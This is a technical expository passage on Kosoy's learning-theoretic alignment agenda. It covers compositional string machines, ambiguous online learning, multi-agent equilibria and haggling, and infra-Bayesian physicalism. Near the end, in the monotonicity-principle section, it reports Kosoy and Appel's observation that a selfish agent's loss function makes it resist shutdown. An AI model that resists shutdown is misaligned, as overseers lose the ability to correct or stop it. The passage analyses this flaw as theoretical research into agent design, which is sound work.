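The number of states also multiplies in finite automata. An automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s repeats with period 30 has to remember the first 30 symbols, so it needs at least 2^30 states, or about a billion. Thirty small automata can do the same check together, with fewer than 100 states each. Each one starts at a different position and checks that every thirtieth symbol from there is the same.

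*String machines* are Kosoy's language for connecting such parts. Each part is a *transducer*, an automaton that reads input and produces output, and a diagram shows which outputs feed which inputs. The language can describe MDPs. Because the inputs can be trees or graphs as well as strings, it can also describe beliefs about computer programs, which a metacognitive agent needs.

A transducer can output the diagram of another machine, which a component called a *meta-vertex* then runs. In this language, checking whether two strings are equal requires a meta-vertex. A transducer first turns one string into a chain of small machines, one for each symbol. The meta-vertex then feeds the other string into the chain, where each machine checks the leading symbol, removes it and passes on the rest. The final machine checks that nothing is left.

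If machines can build machines without limit, the language can express any computer program, and the agent has AIXI's problems again. Limiting the number of levels ensures that the machine eventually stops, but it may still run for a very long time. In Kosoy's original sketch, a transducer could multiply the size of its output by a constant factor with each symbol it read. With a factor of 2, 100 symbols of input might produce an output 2^100 times as large.

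Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, introduced a way to control this growth. They give each piece of data a *degree*, a whole number that measures its size, and restrict how much a transducer can add to it. Under mild conditions, a transducer with finitely many output states satisfies

degree of output ≤ a · (degree of main input) + b · (largest degree among other inputs) + c,

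where a, b and c depend on the transducer but not on its inputs. It follows that in a fixed machine without a meta-vertex, the total size of the transducers' main inputs grows at most linearly with the size of what enters the machine.

The size can still grow exponentially with the number of parts. For example, thirty transducers in a row that each double the size of their input produce an output about a billion times larger than the original input. Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore also prove sufficient conditions for machines that build other machines to run in polynomial time.

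Their results concern how efficiently a known, deterministic machine can be run. An agent would also have to find good policies for environments described in this language and identify an unknown machine from data. Kosoy still lists both problems as open. The theory of more general string machines is less secure, because David Jaz Myers found an error in one version. Kosoy thinks she can probably fix it by changing the setting.

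### Infra-Bayesian logic

*Infra-Bayesian logic* combines logic with imprecise probability. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is red" corresponds to a set, and joining two predicates with "and" gives the overlap of their sets. In infra-Bayesian logic, predicates correspond to infradistributions. For example, the statements "the chance of rain is at least 0.4" and "the chance of rain is at most 0.6" together give a credal set in which the chance of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Kosoy finds this a natural way to describe infra-Bayesian versions of MDPs.

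She would prefer a higher-order logic, whose formulas can refer to predicates as well as to objects. But technical difficulties have so far prevented a complete *semantics*, the rules that give every formula a meaning. Some hypotheses in this language therefore make no definite predictions, which rules out proofs about how well an agent could learn them. A first-order version, which refers only to objects, has a full semantics but seems less natural for describing environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also mentions hints, not yet confirmed, that the simplest version, which has no objects at all, may be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-hard.

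### Learning one part at a time

An agent could also build its model one part at a time. This requires a definition of a partial model and a criterion for having learned one. A credal set is a partial model, but under the maximin rule, how the agent treats what the set leaves open depends on its reward. Intuitively, learning how cars move should not depend so much on where the agent wants to drive.

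Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, proposes a standard that doesn't involve reward. In each round, a learner sees an instance x, such as the text of a computer program so far, and predicts a set α of labels that might come next. It then sees the actual label y. A hypothesis gives the set of permitted labels for every instance. If h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

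y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The prediction must include what happens and exclude everything h* rules out. In Python, for example, only another equals sign can follow "2=". After "2==", a digit or a letter is possible but a hash sign is not.

If the learner lists too few labels, it may make an *overconfidence* mistake, in which y falls outside α. If it lists too many, α may contain a forbidden label, which is an *underconfidence* mistake that the learner may never detect.

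One of Kosoy's examples works like an endless corridor of doors. One door is permanently locked, and any other may be open or closed on each visit. A learner that always predicts "open or closed" is wrong every time it visits the locked door. A learner that predicts "closed" at each new door could find all of them open. It does better to predict "open or closed" until it has found a door closed m times and never open, and then to predict "closed" until it finds that door open. The locked door costs it at most m mistakes, and each other door at most one, which can happen only after m earlier visits. Over N visits, the total is at most

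m + N/m,

or 2√N if m = √N. For 10,000 visits this gives a limit of 200 mistakes, and it follows from Kosoy's theorem that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

The theorem classifies all such problems with a finite number of labels. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), the version published in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, states the result using two numbers. The *Littlestone dimension* here is the number of mistakes an adversary could force if the learner saw all the permitted labels after every round. For the doors this is 1, because the learner would make a mistake only on its first visit to the locked door. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner sees only the actual label.

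| Littlestone dimension | Ambiguous dimension | Best limit on mistakes over N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | A constant |
| Finite | Infinite | About √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| Infinite | Infinite | Proportional to N |

Classical online learning, where each instance has a single correct label, has no √N case. It also handles large numbers of hypotheses better. With a million hypotheses, a classical learner can keep its mistakes below 20, but a corridor of a million doors can force 999,999 mistakes over a trillion visits. The same difficulty arises in *apple tasting*, an older problem where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy proves that one can translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same best limit on mistakes.

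These results give little information about computing time. In each round, the algorithm that achieves the best possible limit compares every set of labels and calculates a version of the ambiguous dimension for each. With 30 labels, there are more than a billion sets. The theory also requires the true hypothesis to be in the learner's class, although that hypothesis can leave some things unspecified, as in infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy reports that the classical methods for dropping this requirement don't seem to work here.

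She conjectures that compositionality is a key missing part of the explanation for how efficient algorithms can have strong guarantees on new data. She announced *Ambiguous Online Learning* as her first rigorous work on compositional learning. She says that in unpublished results, the ambiguous dimension behaves well under some ways of breaking a hypothesis class into parts, but that her attempts to turn this into efficient algorithms have not produced much. Her work with Appel suggests an easier problem, in which the learner predicts only one label. She is now more optimistic about other approaches. *Ambiguous Online Learning* therefore gives a precise account of one kind of partial model, but does not provide the feasible learner that the frugal universal prior needs.

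### Has deep learning already found the prior?

Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as the transformers used in current language models, already learn efficiently under a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of which patterns neural networks tend to learn, and why those patterns carry over to new data, would also show what that prior is.

Cataltepe and Kosoy give a related argument. Suppose a machine learning algorithm behaves approximately like a reinforcement learner whose hypotheses are automata. If its environment is too complex for an automaton of manageable size, the algorithm must be using some more compact structure, because its memory and running time are limited. This supports the search for a compositional language, but it doesn't show that networks meet the four conditions. A network can predict well on familiar data without having a regret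 bound, and efficient prediction doesn't guarantee efficient planning.

Kosoy gives two reasons for not prioritizing deep learning theory. Academic researchers already give it a lot of attention, including through *singular learning theory*, which uses geometry to study how models learn, and she fears that a major breakthrough would make AI systems more capable. She still thinks it reasonable for alignment researchers to work on the subject if they are especially well placed to contribute and disciplined enough to withhold dangerous results.

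The best argument for this route is that neural networks already learn from complex data with a feasible amount of compute, whereas none of Kosoy's three languages has an efficient learner with a proven regret bound. A theory of networks would also apply directly to the systems that companies build. Academics already study networks heavily, which is a good reason for a small group to work on something else, as long as the academic work covers the guarantees that alignment needs and not just accuracy. The concern about capabilities is a weaker reason to prefer Kosoy's own route, because an explicit frugal universal prior with an efficient learner would help people build powerful agents, whichever route led to it. She acknowledges that the concern may apply to other parts of the agenda.

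## What is known about several learning agents together?

A prior rich enough for the real world has to cover other agents, some as complex as the agent itself. These agents can't simulate one another, but they can still use Bayes' rule to learn what to expect if each one's prior gives some probability to what the others will actually do.

Game theorists usually describe the result of several agents learning together as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they choose optimally given their beliefs and their priors contain a *grain of truth*. This means that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually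 use.

### The grain of truth problem

The difficulty is to find a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. A player's reward per round might be:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
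|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best reply, so both players have a grain of truth.

Adding *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. Suppose a patient player thinks the other is 60% likely to defect in every round and 40% likely to play tit-for-tat. The best plan is to defect once and then, if the other player cooperated in that round, cooperate from then on. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, so an opponent who considers only that class gives the plan zero probability. Adding the plan to the class allows new beliefs, and the best reply to some of them may again lie outside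 the class. John Nachbar, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that various desirable properties of such a class can't all hold at once.

### Agents that share an oracle

Leike and colleagues found a large class of strategies that contains best replies to its own members. These strategies are programs that can query a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability equals p.

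This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce guesses that converge to such an oracle, though it never indicates how close they are.

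Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof for players who repeatedly play a game they know. When players don't know the game, Bayesian paranoia can keep them from ever trying a good action. *Thompson sampling* avoids this because each player picks a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it for a while, as the agent in Kosoy's delegative learning does. Players using this method converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game, although the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

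Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents have to use the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob each drive on whichever side the oracle predicts for the other. An oracle can consistently predict left for both or right for both. If Alice's oracle predicts left and Bob's predicts right, Alice drives on the left, Bob drives on the right, and both predictions are wrong. Alice could soon learn that Bob keeps right, but her hypotheses are not guaranteed to include everything he might do with a different oracle. The theorem therefore suits agents designed to use the same oracle. Copies of one AI system might meet that condition, but an AI and a human would not.

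### Zero-sum games

Kosoy considers the two-player *zero-sum game* a straightforward case. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the opponent has the same goal as Murphy, the imagined adversary in maximin choice. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a hypothesis that describes the rules and leaves the opponent's moves open. This hypothesis is true of every opponent, so neither player has to simulate the other.

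In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that two such agents necessarily converge to a Nash equilibrium in a stochastic game, whose state changes with the players' moves. She assumes that both can randomise their moves and that each has a suitable model of the game among its hypotheses. The agents must also be able to learn those hypotheses, which generally means the game has no traps.

She doesn't give a proof, but the argument is short once both agents have regret bounds. Let v be the average reward that the first player can guarantee per round, and let r₁ and r₂ be the two players' maximum regrets over T rounds. The first player's expected total is at least Tv − r₁ against any opponent, while the second player keeps it to at most Tv + r₂. Neither can therefore gain more than

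(r₁ + r₂)/T

per round by changing policy alone. If each regret is at most 10√T, that is 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million.

Kosoy's bandit theorem gives regret bounds for games that repeat a single round, and her work with Appel covers some games played in episodes. Neither covers a stochastic game that never restarts, so they don't fully establish her claim. The method also does badly when players share interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who treats the other as Murphy defects and can count on only 1 per round, although both could earn 2 by cooperating.

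### Can noise rule out mutual defection?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection by both players is a Nash equilibrium. If the players are patient, mutual tit-for-tat is another. Kosoy suggests that small random errors might explain why agents would end up cooperating.

In a *logit equilibrium*, each player chooses a strategy with probability proportional to e^(λU). Here U is the strategy's expected total reward, given how the others choose, and λ measures how precisely the player responds to differences in reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the totals are approximately:

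| Strategy | Against constant defection | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Tit-for-tat | 999 | 2,000 |

Suppose the only strategies are constant defection and tit-for-tat, and λ = 0.02. Against a constant defector, a player chooses constant defection only 50.5% of the time, because tit-for-tat scores only one point less, which it loses in the opening round. Mutual defection is therefore not a logit equilibrium. Against an even mix of the two strategies, tit-for-tat earns about 500 points more than constant defection, so the player chooses it over 99.99% of the time. In the only equilibrium, both players choose tit-for-tat almost all the time.

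Kosoy's argument applies only when the precision λ is much larger than 1 − γ but much smaller than 1. With λ = 20, the single point lost in the opening round matters so much that mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again.

Kosoy allows eight strategies, each with a first move and a fixed reply to each possible last move by the opponent, and this weakens the case for tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation also earns 2,000, and defecting once before cooperating forever earns about 1,999. A noisy player would therefore choose each of these three strategies about a third of the time. Two of them never punish defection, so constant defection would earn about 2.3 per round against this mixture. If the chance of meeting tit-for-tat were at least two thirds, exploiting the other two would earn no more than 2 per round in the long run. Cooperation may therefore survive in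 a mixture of strategies, but pure tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium when all eight are allowed. Kosoy's sketch compares tit-for-tat only with constant defection.

She conjectures that in any repeated game where players use finite-state machines with enough states, every logit equilibrium approaches *Pareto efficiency* for λ in this range. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. She has not proved the conjecture or settled its exact form, including whether the number of states needs an upper limit. Even a proof would not show that learning agents reach a logit equilibrium.

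### Copies of the same agent

Cooperation is easier to explain between exact copies. If two copies play the prisoner's dilemma and share any source of randomness, each can learn that the other always makes the same move. The only possible outcomes are then a payoff of 2 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting, and even a simple learner finds the better one.

Copies may also have different roles, such as buyer and seller. Kosoy treats each copy as playing against a version of Newcomb's predictor, which correctly predicts what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns the roles. She calls the resulting hypothesis a *clone law*. The best policy under it maximises

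Σ (prior probability of a role) × (expected reward in that role).

Suppose one agreement gives the buyer 9 and the seller 3, while another gives each of them 5. If both roles are equally likely, the averages are 6 and 5, so the agents choose the unequal agreement. If the prior gives the buyer's role a probability of 0.2, the averages are 4.2 and 5, so they choose the equal one. The prior therefore determines which agreement counts as fair, and agents can't correct it by learning, because their observations don't reveal how likely they were to receive a different role.

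A clone law is hard to learn efficiently because the model's state must include a prediction of the agent's whole relevant policy. Finding natural classes of such laws with efficient learning algorithms is an open problem. Agents with different goals could count as copies if each first learned its own utility function and had a policy for every function it might have received. Kosoy also hopes to show that agents with slightly different priors behave almost like copies, but so far this is only a proposal.

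### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Hanna Gabor wrote *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) under Kosoy's guidance at MATS, a research training programme. It describes agents that don't have to be copies of each other. They start with high demands and lower them as their hypotheses fail. Kosoy later called this the most promising direction for a theory of multiple agents.

Each player knows its own rewards and has a finite list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a small state machine that says which moves the others might make, without giving probabilities, so a single forbidden move refutes it. One hypothesis on the list allows everything, which means that the player never runs out. The player then repeats these steps:

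1. It discards every hypothesis that past moves have refuted.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest reward.
3. It picks one of them at random, according to its prior.
4. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until some move refutes it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start out hoping for 3 per round, so both defect. This refutes each player's hypothesis that the other would tolerate defection, and they move on to less ambitious hypotheses. If they lower their demands at about the same rate, they may end up cooperating most of the time. A player who concedes somewhat faster may end up always cooperating and averaging 1.5 per round, while the other defects in, say, a quarter of the rounds and averages 2.25. A player who concedes much faster will probably settle for mutual defection. Conceding slowly can therefore be an advantage, which gives designers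 a reason to build agents that do so.

The players need compatible demands, but they also have to start cooperating at the same time. Gabor therefore gives each player *password hypotheses*, which predict that the others will cooperate once that player has made a particular sequence of moves. Suppose Bob begins a five-move password in round 9 and Alice begins a three-move one in round 11. Both finish in round 13 and cooperate from round 14, so neither hypothesis fails. If Bob's password had one more move and that move was a defection, it would have refuted Alice's hypothesis. Gabor expects that, with enough passwords of varied lengths, the players will finish together at some point before the passwords run out.

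She proves a guarantee for one agent at a time. If hypothesis h is true and promises an average reward of V(h), the agent's discounted average reward is at least

V(h) − (1 − γ) · 3|H|N²R,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them and R is the range of the reward. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states each, the prisoner's dilemma gives a possible shortfall of 900,000 · (1 − γ). To keep this below 0.01, the agent has to look about 90 million rounds ahead. The proof also assumes that from any state of a hypothesis, the agent can get back to the start, which excludes an opponent who never forgives a defection.

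This guarantee doesn't establish cooperation. If the only true hypothesis on the list is the one that allows everything, the guaranteed reward is just 1 per round, the same as for constant defection. Gabor conjectures that when a game has a single Pareto-efficient outcome, the players will find it, provided that passwords keep a fixed share of the prior as the hypotheses grow larger. For two-player games in general, she conjectures that play ends either near a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one player getting only the reward it could have guaranteed alone. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy described the argument as informal and not yet a rigorous conjecture.

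Haggling requires less coordination than a shared oracle, since the players can have different priors and different lists of hypotheses. But they must all use this optimistic kind of algorithm and share enough passwords. Kosoy thinks it plausible that strong guarantees will hold only between agents of the same type, but also plausible that they will hold for any sufficiently rational agents.

With three players, haggling can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3, and if they lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob settle on 2. This gives (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have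 been better for all three. Kosoy says that a two-player game always has at least one Pareto-efficient outcome at which haggling can stop, but she doesn't know whether this is true for larger groups.

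## Does infra-Bayesian physicalism remove the agent's privileged viewpoint?

All the agents described so far receive observations through one channel and act through another. Researchers call this picture *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In physics there is no such separation, because an agent's sensors are also matter. In late 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (IBP), in which hypotheses describe a physical world and the computations that run in it, including the agent itself. An April 2022 episode of AXRP described IBP as a formal theory of *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of.

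### What the privileged viewpoint costs

The laws of physics don't by themselves predict anyone's observations. An agent like AIXI also needs a *bridge rule*, which picks out its camera in the physical world and translates the camera's state into observations. It needs another rule to translate its outputs into physical movements. Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. The agent also starts out considering itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long.

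If someone throws a towel over the camera, the event is simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations: every pixel is black. Suppose it takes 12 extra bits to add "and from then on the laws of nature change" to a hypothesis. The altered version then starts with 1/4,096 of the original's weight, and no evidence can reduce that ratio until the camera first goes dark, because both versions make the same predictions up to then. In the language of physics, the same exception would have to describe the camera in terms of particles, which might take many thousands of bits.

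One reply is that Solomonoff's method soon makes up for a long bridge rule, since its number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the best hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel answer that a long bridge rule slows practical learners much more. In one known bound for bandits, the time needed grows with the square of the prior's entropy, and in the password game the time doubles with every bit. A few mistakes can also be fatal. A false hypothesis that needs 500 fewer bits than the true one starts with 2^500 times the true one's weight, and simulation-based attacks exploit this kind of advantage.

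A Cartesian agent also can't use its own existence as evidence, because all its hypotheses take that existence for granted instead of explaining it. People, in contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains how they came to be here, and they then use the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

*Law without law*, an article in the journal *Quantum*, treats the observer's viewpoint as a starting point rather than a defect. It derives an objective world from the states of an observer, as a statistical regularity that emerges in the long run. Kosoy and Appel instead derive the observer from the world.

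### Hypotheses about physics and computation

An IBP hypothesis involves computational universes and physical states. A *computational universe*, written y, is a complete list of outputs for some finite set of programs, and Γ is the set of all such lists. Most of them contain errors, such as giving 42 as the product of 7 and 9. The agent doesn't know which list is right, because it doesn't have time to run every program. A *physical state*, written x, is a full description of the physical world in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as atoms, fields or everyday objects, and Φ is the set of physical states.

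The hypothesis itself, Θ, is a joint belief about the two. For example, it may link the output of a program that simulates the weather to the actual weather. Formally, Θ is a closed convex set of *contributions*. A contribution is like a probability distribution over pairs (y, x), except that its total may be less than one, and Θ contains every contribution smaller than one it already contains. At least one member must be a full distribution. This is infra-Bayesianism with losses in place of rewards, so the agent evaluates a loss function L by its worst case:

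Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(y, x) · L(y, x).

Any missing probability counts as zero loss.

### The bridge transform

To work out from Θ which programs the universe runs, IBP adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with multiplication. If every universe in α gives 63 as the product of 7 and 9, something in the physical world depends on that product. Perhaps someone worked it out, or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If the product varies across the universes in α, nothing in the physical world depends on it, and the universe is not running the computation.

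The *bridge transform* of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

Here elΓ is the set of all pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. The first condition therefore rules out any triple whose α excludes its own y. The second describes a test with three steps:

1. Choose any function s and replace each y with s(y), leaving α and x alone. This is the effect of (s × id)∗.
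2. Delete every triple in which s(y) lies outside α. This is the effect of χ.
3. Drop α from the triples that remain, which is the effect of pr. The result must belong to Θ.

The test makes sense if α contains all the answers the physical facts leave open. One could then swap the right answers for any others in α without changing anything physical, so the agent's original belief must also allow those answers combined with the same physical facts.

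### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical object, a lamp. The agent has no idea what the output is. The universe runs the program if α is {0} or {1}, but not if α is {0, 1}.

First, suppose the lamp copies the output, so Θ allows only (0, off) and (1, on). In the triple (0, {0, 1}, off), the program doesn't run. Replacing 0 with 1 gives (1, off), which Θ forbids, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, off) passes, because the same replacement puts the output outside α and the triple is deleted. The universe must therefore be running the program.

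If the lamp instead stays off whatever the output is, Θ allows (0, off) and (1, off), so the triple (0, {0, 1}, off) passes, but so does (0, {0}, off). The transform therefore allows the program to be running even though its output doesn't affect the lamp. In general, the transform can establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on the program.

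Finally, suppose the lamp is noisy. It is on with probability 0.8 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if the output is 0. A triple in which the program doesn't run must remain allowed when its output is replaced by either 0 or 1. The total weight of such triples is therefore at most 0.3 with the lamp on (the smaller of 0.8 and 0.3) and at most 0.2 with the lamp off (the smaller of 0.2 and 0.7). This limits the probability that the program doesn't run to 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, the limit is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of physical states.

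| Lamp | Highest probability that the program runs | Highest probability that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always off | 1 | 1 |

### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

The last row depends on the agent having no odds for the output. Suppose a Bayesian agent instead gives the output 1 a definite probability q, and the lamp is always off. Let u be the probability that the program doesn't run, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities that it runs and outputs 0 or 1. Replacing every output with 0 leaves a weight of u + r₀, and replacing every output with 1 leaves u + r₁. The test therefore requires

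u + r₀ ≤ 1 − q and u + r₁ ≤ q.

Adding these gives 2u + r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1. In a full distribution u + r₀ + r₁ = 1, so u must be zero. Under the transform, the universe therefore counts as running the program, although nothing in the world depends on it. If the contributions total less than one, u can be above zero, unless the agent is certain of the output. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

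An IBP agent must also avoid assigning probabilities to its own future behaviour. Otherwise, when it considered a policy it thought unlikely, it would have to discard most of the probability in its hypothesis. The discarded probability counts as zero loss, so the least likely policies would look perfect, as if they led to Nirvana.

### How the agent finds itself and compares policies

Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history h of actions and observations and outputs an action. Given y and α, h is *real* if the universe has run G at every earlier step of h, G output the actions that h records, and the outputs that the agent's computer has reported agree with y. The agent locates itself by finding out which histories the universe runs G on. It needs no bridge rule, and a hypothesis may contain any number of copies of the agent, including none.

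To evaluate a policy π, the agent considers the set

C(π) = all pairs (y, α) in which G's action equals π(h) for every real history h.

The loss of π is then the highest expected loss among the contributions in

Σ ζ(i) · Br(Θᵢ)

that give weight only to pairs in C(π). Here ζ(i) is the prior probability of hypothesis i. The agent transforms each hypothesis separately and drops its physical states before it mixes them, because one hypothesis may speak of atoms and another of fields. Mixing first can also destroy information. Suppose the lamp copies the output according to one hypothesis and shows the opposite according to the other. The universe runs the program in both cases, but in an even mixture that forgets which hypothesis is which, the lamp no longer reveals the output.

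C(π) is the framework's account of counterfactuals. Updateless decision theory would instead require G to follow π on every history, real or not. Kosoy and Appel rejected this because it makes the agent responsible for copies that someone has given false memories. A learner has to trust its own memory, so they saw no hope of proving that an agent responsible for such copies learns. They called their narrower definition "fair" but tentative, since they had only one result to support it.

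This way of comparing policies lets the agent use its own existence as evidence. Suppose two theories have equal prior probability, and the agent exists with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. One action reduces loss by one unit if the first theory is true, and another does the same if the second is true. The agent can act only where it exists, so the first action reduces expected loss by 0.45 and the second by 0.05. A theory under which every possible action happens somewhere regardless of the policy also usually has little influence on the comparison.

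Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent agent like AIXI would need a great deal of data to start reasoning like a physicalist, even though AIXI's prior includes every computable way of predicting observations. The physicalist's beliefs, rewritten as a prior over observations, would have to contain the agent's own source code. That code is complex by AIXI's standards, so the agent gives these beliefs little initial weight. A physicalist agent faces the same penalty if it has to learn that the world is Cartesian.

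### Value as a matter of which computations run

Utility could not simply be a function of the physical state, because the set of possible physical states, Φ, changes from one hypothesis to the next. An agent that values paperclips may find that the best theory of the world includes only quantum fields. Translating fields back into paperclips would require another bridge rule, with the same biases as the first.

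In IBP, the loss depends instead on the pair (y, α), which describes the outputs of programs and which of those programs the universe runs. This is a *computationalist* view of value. A selfish agent cares about the histories on which the universe runs the agent's program. An agent that wants gliders, the small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, cares whether the universe runs computations of the game in which gliders appear. For an agent that wants diamonds, the designer first has to choose a physical theory that defines them, and the agent then cares about computations of that theory. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values could work the same way, with a "theory of people" in place of the theory of diamonds.

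Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) helps with the problem of value ontology. An aid agency that will never learn whether its bed nets saved anyone can still have a loss function that depends on the recipients' lives. Ogren adds that every IBP agent's loss function has the same domain, which makes it easy to define when two agents want the same thing.

Accepting infra-Bayesian physicalism means accepting that a detailed enough simulation of a diamond counts as a diamond. Many people would accept the equivalent claim about minds, but it is a substantive philosophical assumption, not a result of the mathematics. One commenter objected that information can't be all there is, because reading the label is not the same as drinking the wine. Kosoy later renamed the framework *Formal Computational Realism*, partly because a physical theory has no meaning in the framework until it is combined with beliefs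 about computations, which is arguably the opposite of physicalism.

### What Kosoy and Appel prove

Most of the theorems show that the bridge transform has the properties that a test of whether a program is running should have. They cover finite sets of programs, outputs and physical states.

- The transform always exists, and dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back Θ.
- If a hypothesis becomes more precise, or describes the world in finer detail, the transform never becomes less informative.
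- Extra detail that doesn't depend on any program leaves the conclusions about programs unchanged.
- If one replaces the physical states with the facts that the transform extracted from them and applies it again, the result is the same.
- A small change in Θ produces only a small change in Br(Θ).

They also show that IBP agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesianism where it should. If the world divides into an agent and an environment, and nothing outside the agent runs its program, each policy has the same loss in both theories. This holds even if the agent has a computer, as long as the programs on it are independent of the agent's own. If the agent uses the computer to simulate itself, it should expect to experience the simulation.

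That last consequence causes trouble in puzzles like Newcomb's. If the predictor works by simulating a selfish agent, the agent may count what happens to its simulated self as its own loss, which it wouldn't do in the Cartesian version. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that agents with less selfish goals could avoid, but they left the proof to future work.

The 2021 article gives no regret bound and doesn't define a physicalist counterpart to Solomonoff's prior. It also leaves open how hard the transform is to compute and how to define values in terms of a theory that involves chance.

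The agent's viewpoint may also still be privileged because which programs the universe runs seems to depend partly on what the agent knows. If Θ implies some fact about a program, the transform always counts that fact as physically present, whatever the lamp shows. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, the universe does contain a record of it. A second agent that knew the first to be rational would have to agree. They hoped to turn this into a theorem about agreement between physicalist agents. IBP has removed the special status of the agent's sensors, but without such a theorem it is unclear whether it has also removed that of the agent's mathematical knowledge.

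### The monotonicity principle

Because the transform never rules out that a program is running, the worst case always includes the possibility that more programs run than the physical evidence requires. Whatever loss function L the designer writes down, the agent therefore acts as if it had the loss

L*(y, α) = max of L(y, α′) over all α′ that contain y and lie within α.

A smaller α means that the universe runs more computations, so running an extra one can never raise L* (the *monotonicity principle*).

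Suppose one program is the computation of a mind in agony and another is the computation of a mind in bliss. The designer wants to prevent the first from running and make the second run.

| | Agony, intended loss | Agony, effective loss | Bliss, intended loss | Bliss, effective loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The universe runs it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The universe doesn't run it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

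The agent pursues bliss as intended but is indifferent to agony. It assumes the agony may be happening anyway, so it gains nothing by not causing it. No choice of numbers avoids this, because under the principle, no computation's existence can have negative value.

It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that creating a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself can do no harm. The article's loss function for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, so if one copy has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 90, the total loss is 2. Kosoy and Appel point out that this also makes a selfish agent resist being shut down.

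Most people can imagine a life, or a whole world, worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider four responses. They find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so and people took centuries to stop regarding their minds as metaphysically special. The formalism might also be wrong, or we could accept the principle. Or perhaps an agent can never be sure that death is the end, in which case a preference for death over suffering would express a belief in some kind of afterlife.

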